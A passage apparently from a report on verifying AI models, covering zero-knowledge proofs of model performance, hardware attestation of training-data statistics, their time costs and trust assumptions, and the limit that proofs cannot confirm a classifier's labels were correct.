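*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation by proving how well a finished model predicts text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. Proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof verifies the model's performance, but not what it was trained on. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training can also reveal part of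 how a model was trained, because the public needs to know the training procedure to check them.

Secure hardware is faster. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the problem of proving that a given share of a dataset's records has some attribute. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does this with processors that isolate a program and sign a record of what they ran. Without revealing the dataset, one signed record can link its hash to its statistics, and another can link the same hash to the model trained on it.

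Computing a statistic for BookCorpus, a collection of novels, took about five and a half hours with or without this protection when the data fitted in memory. It took more than nine and a half hours when the software had to read the data from disk, as it would for a corpus of trillions of tokens. The only demonstration of full training used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The method also requires trust in Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware.

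All of these proofs can confirm that a program produced a figure from certain data, but not that the program's labels were right. A developer could prove that a classifier flagged 2% of a corpus as toxic even if the classifier missed half the toxic text. An auditor would still need to check a sample of the labels by hand.
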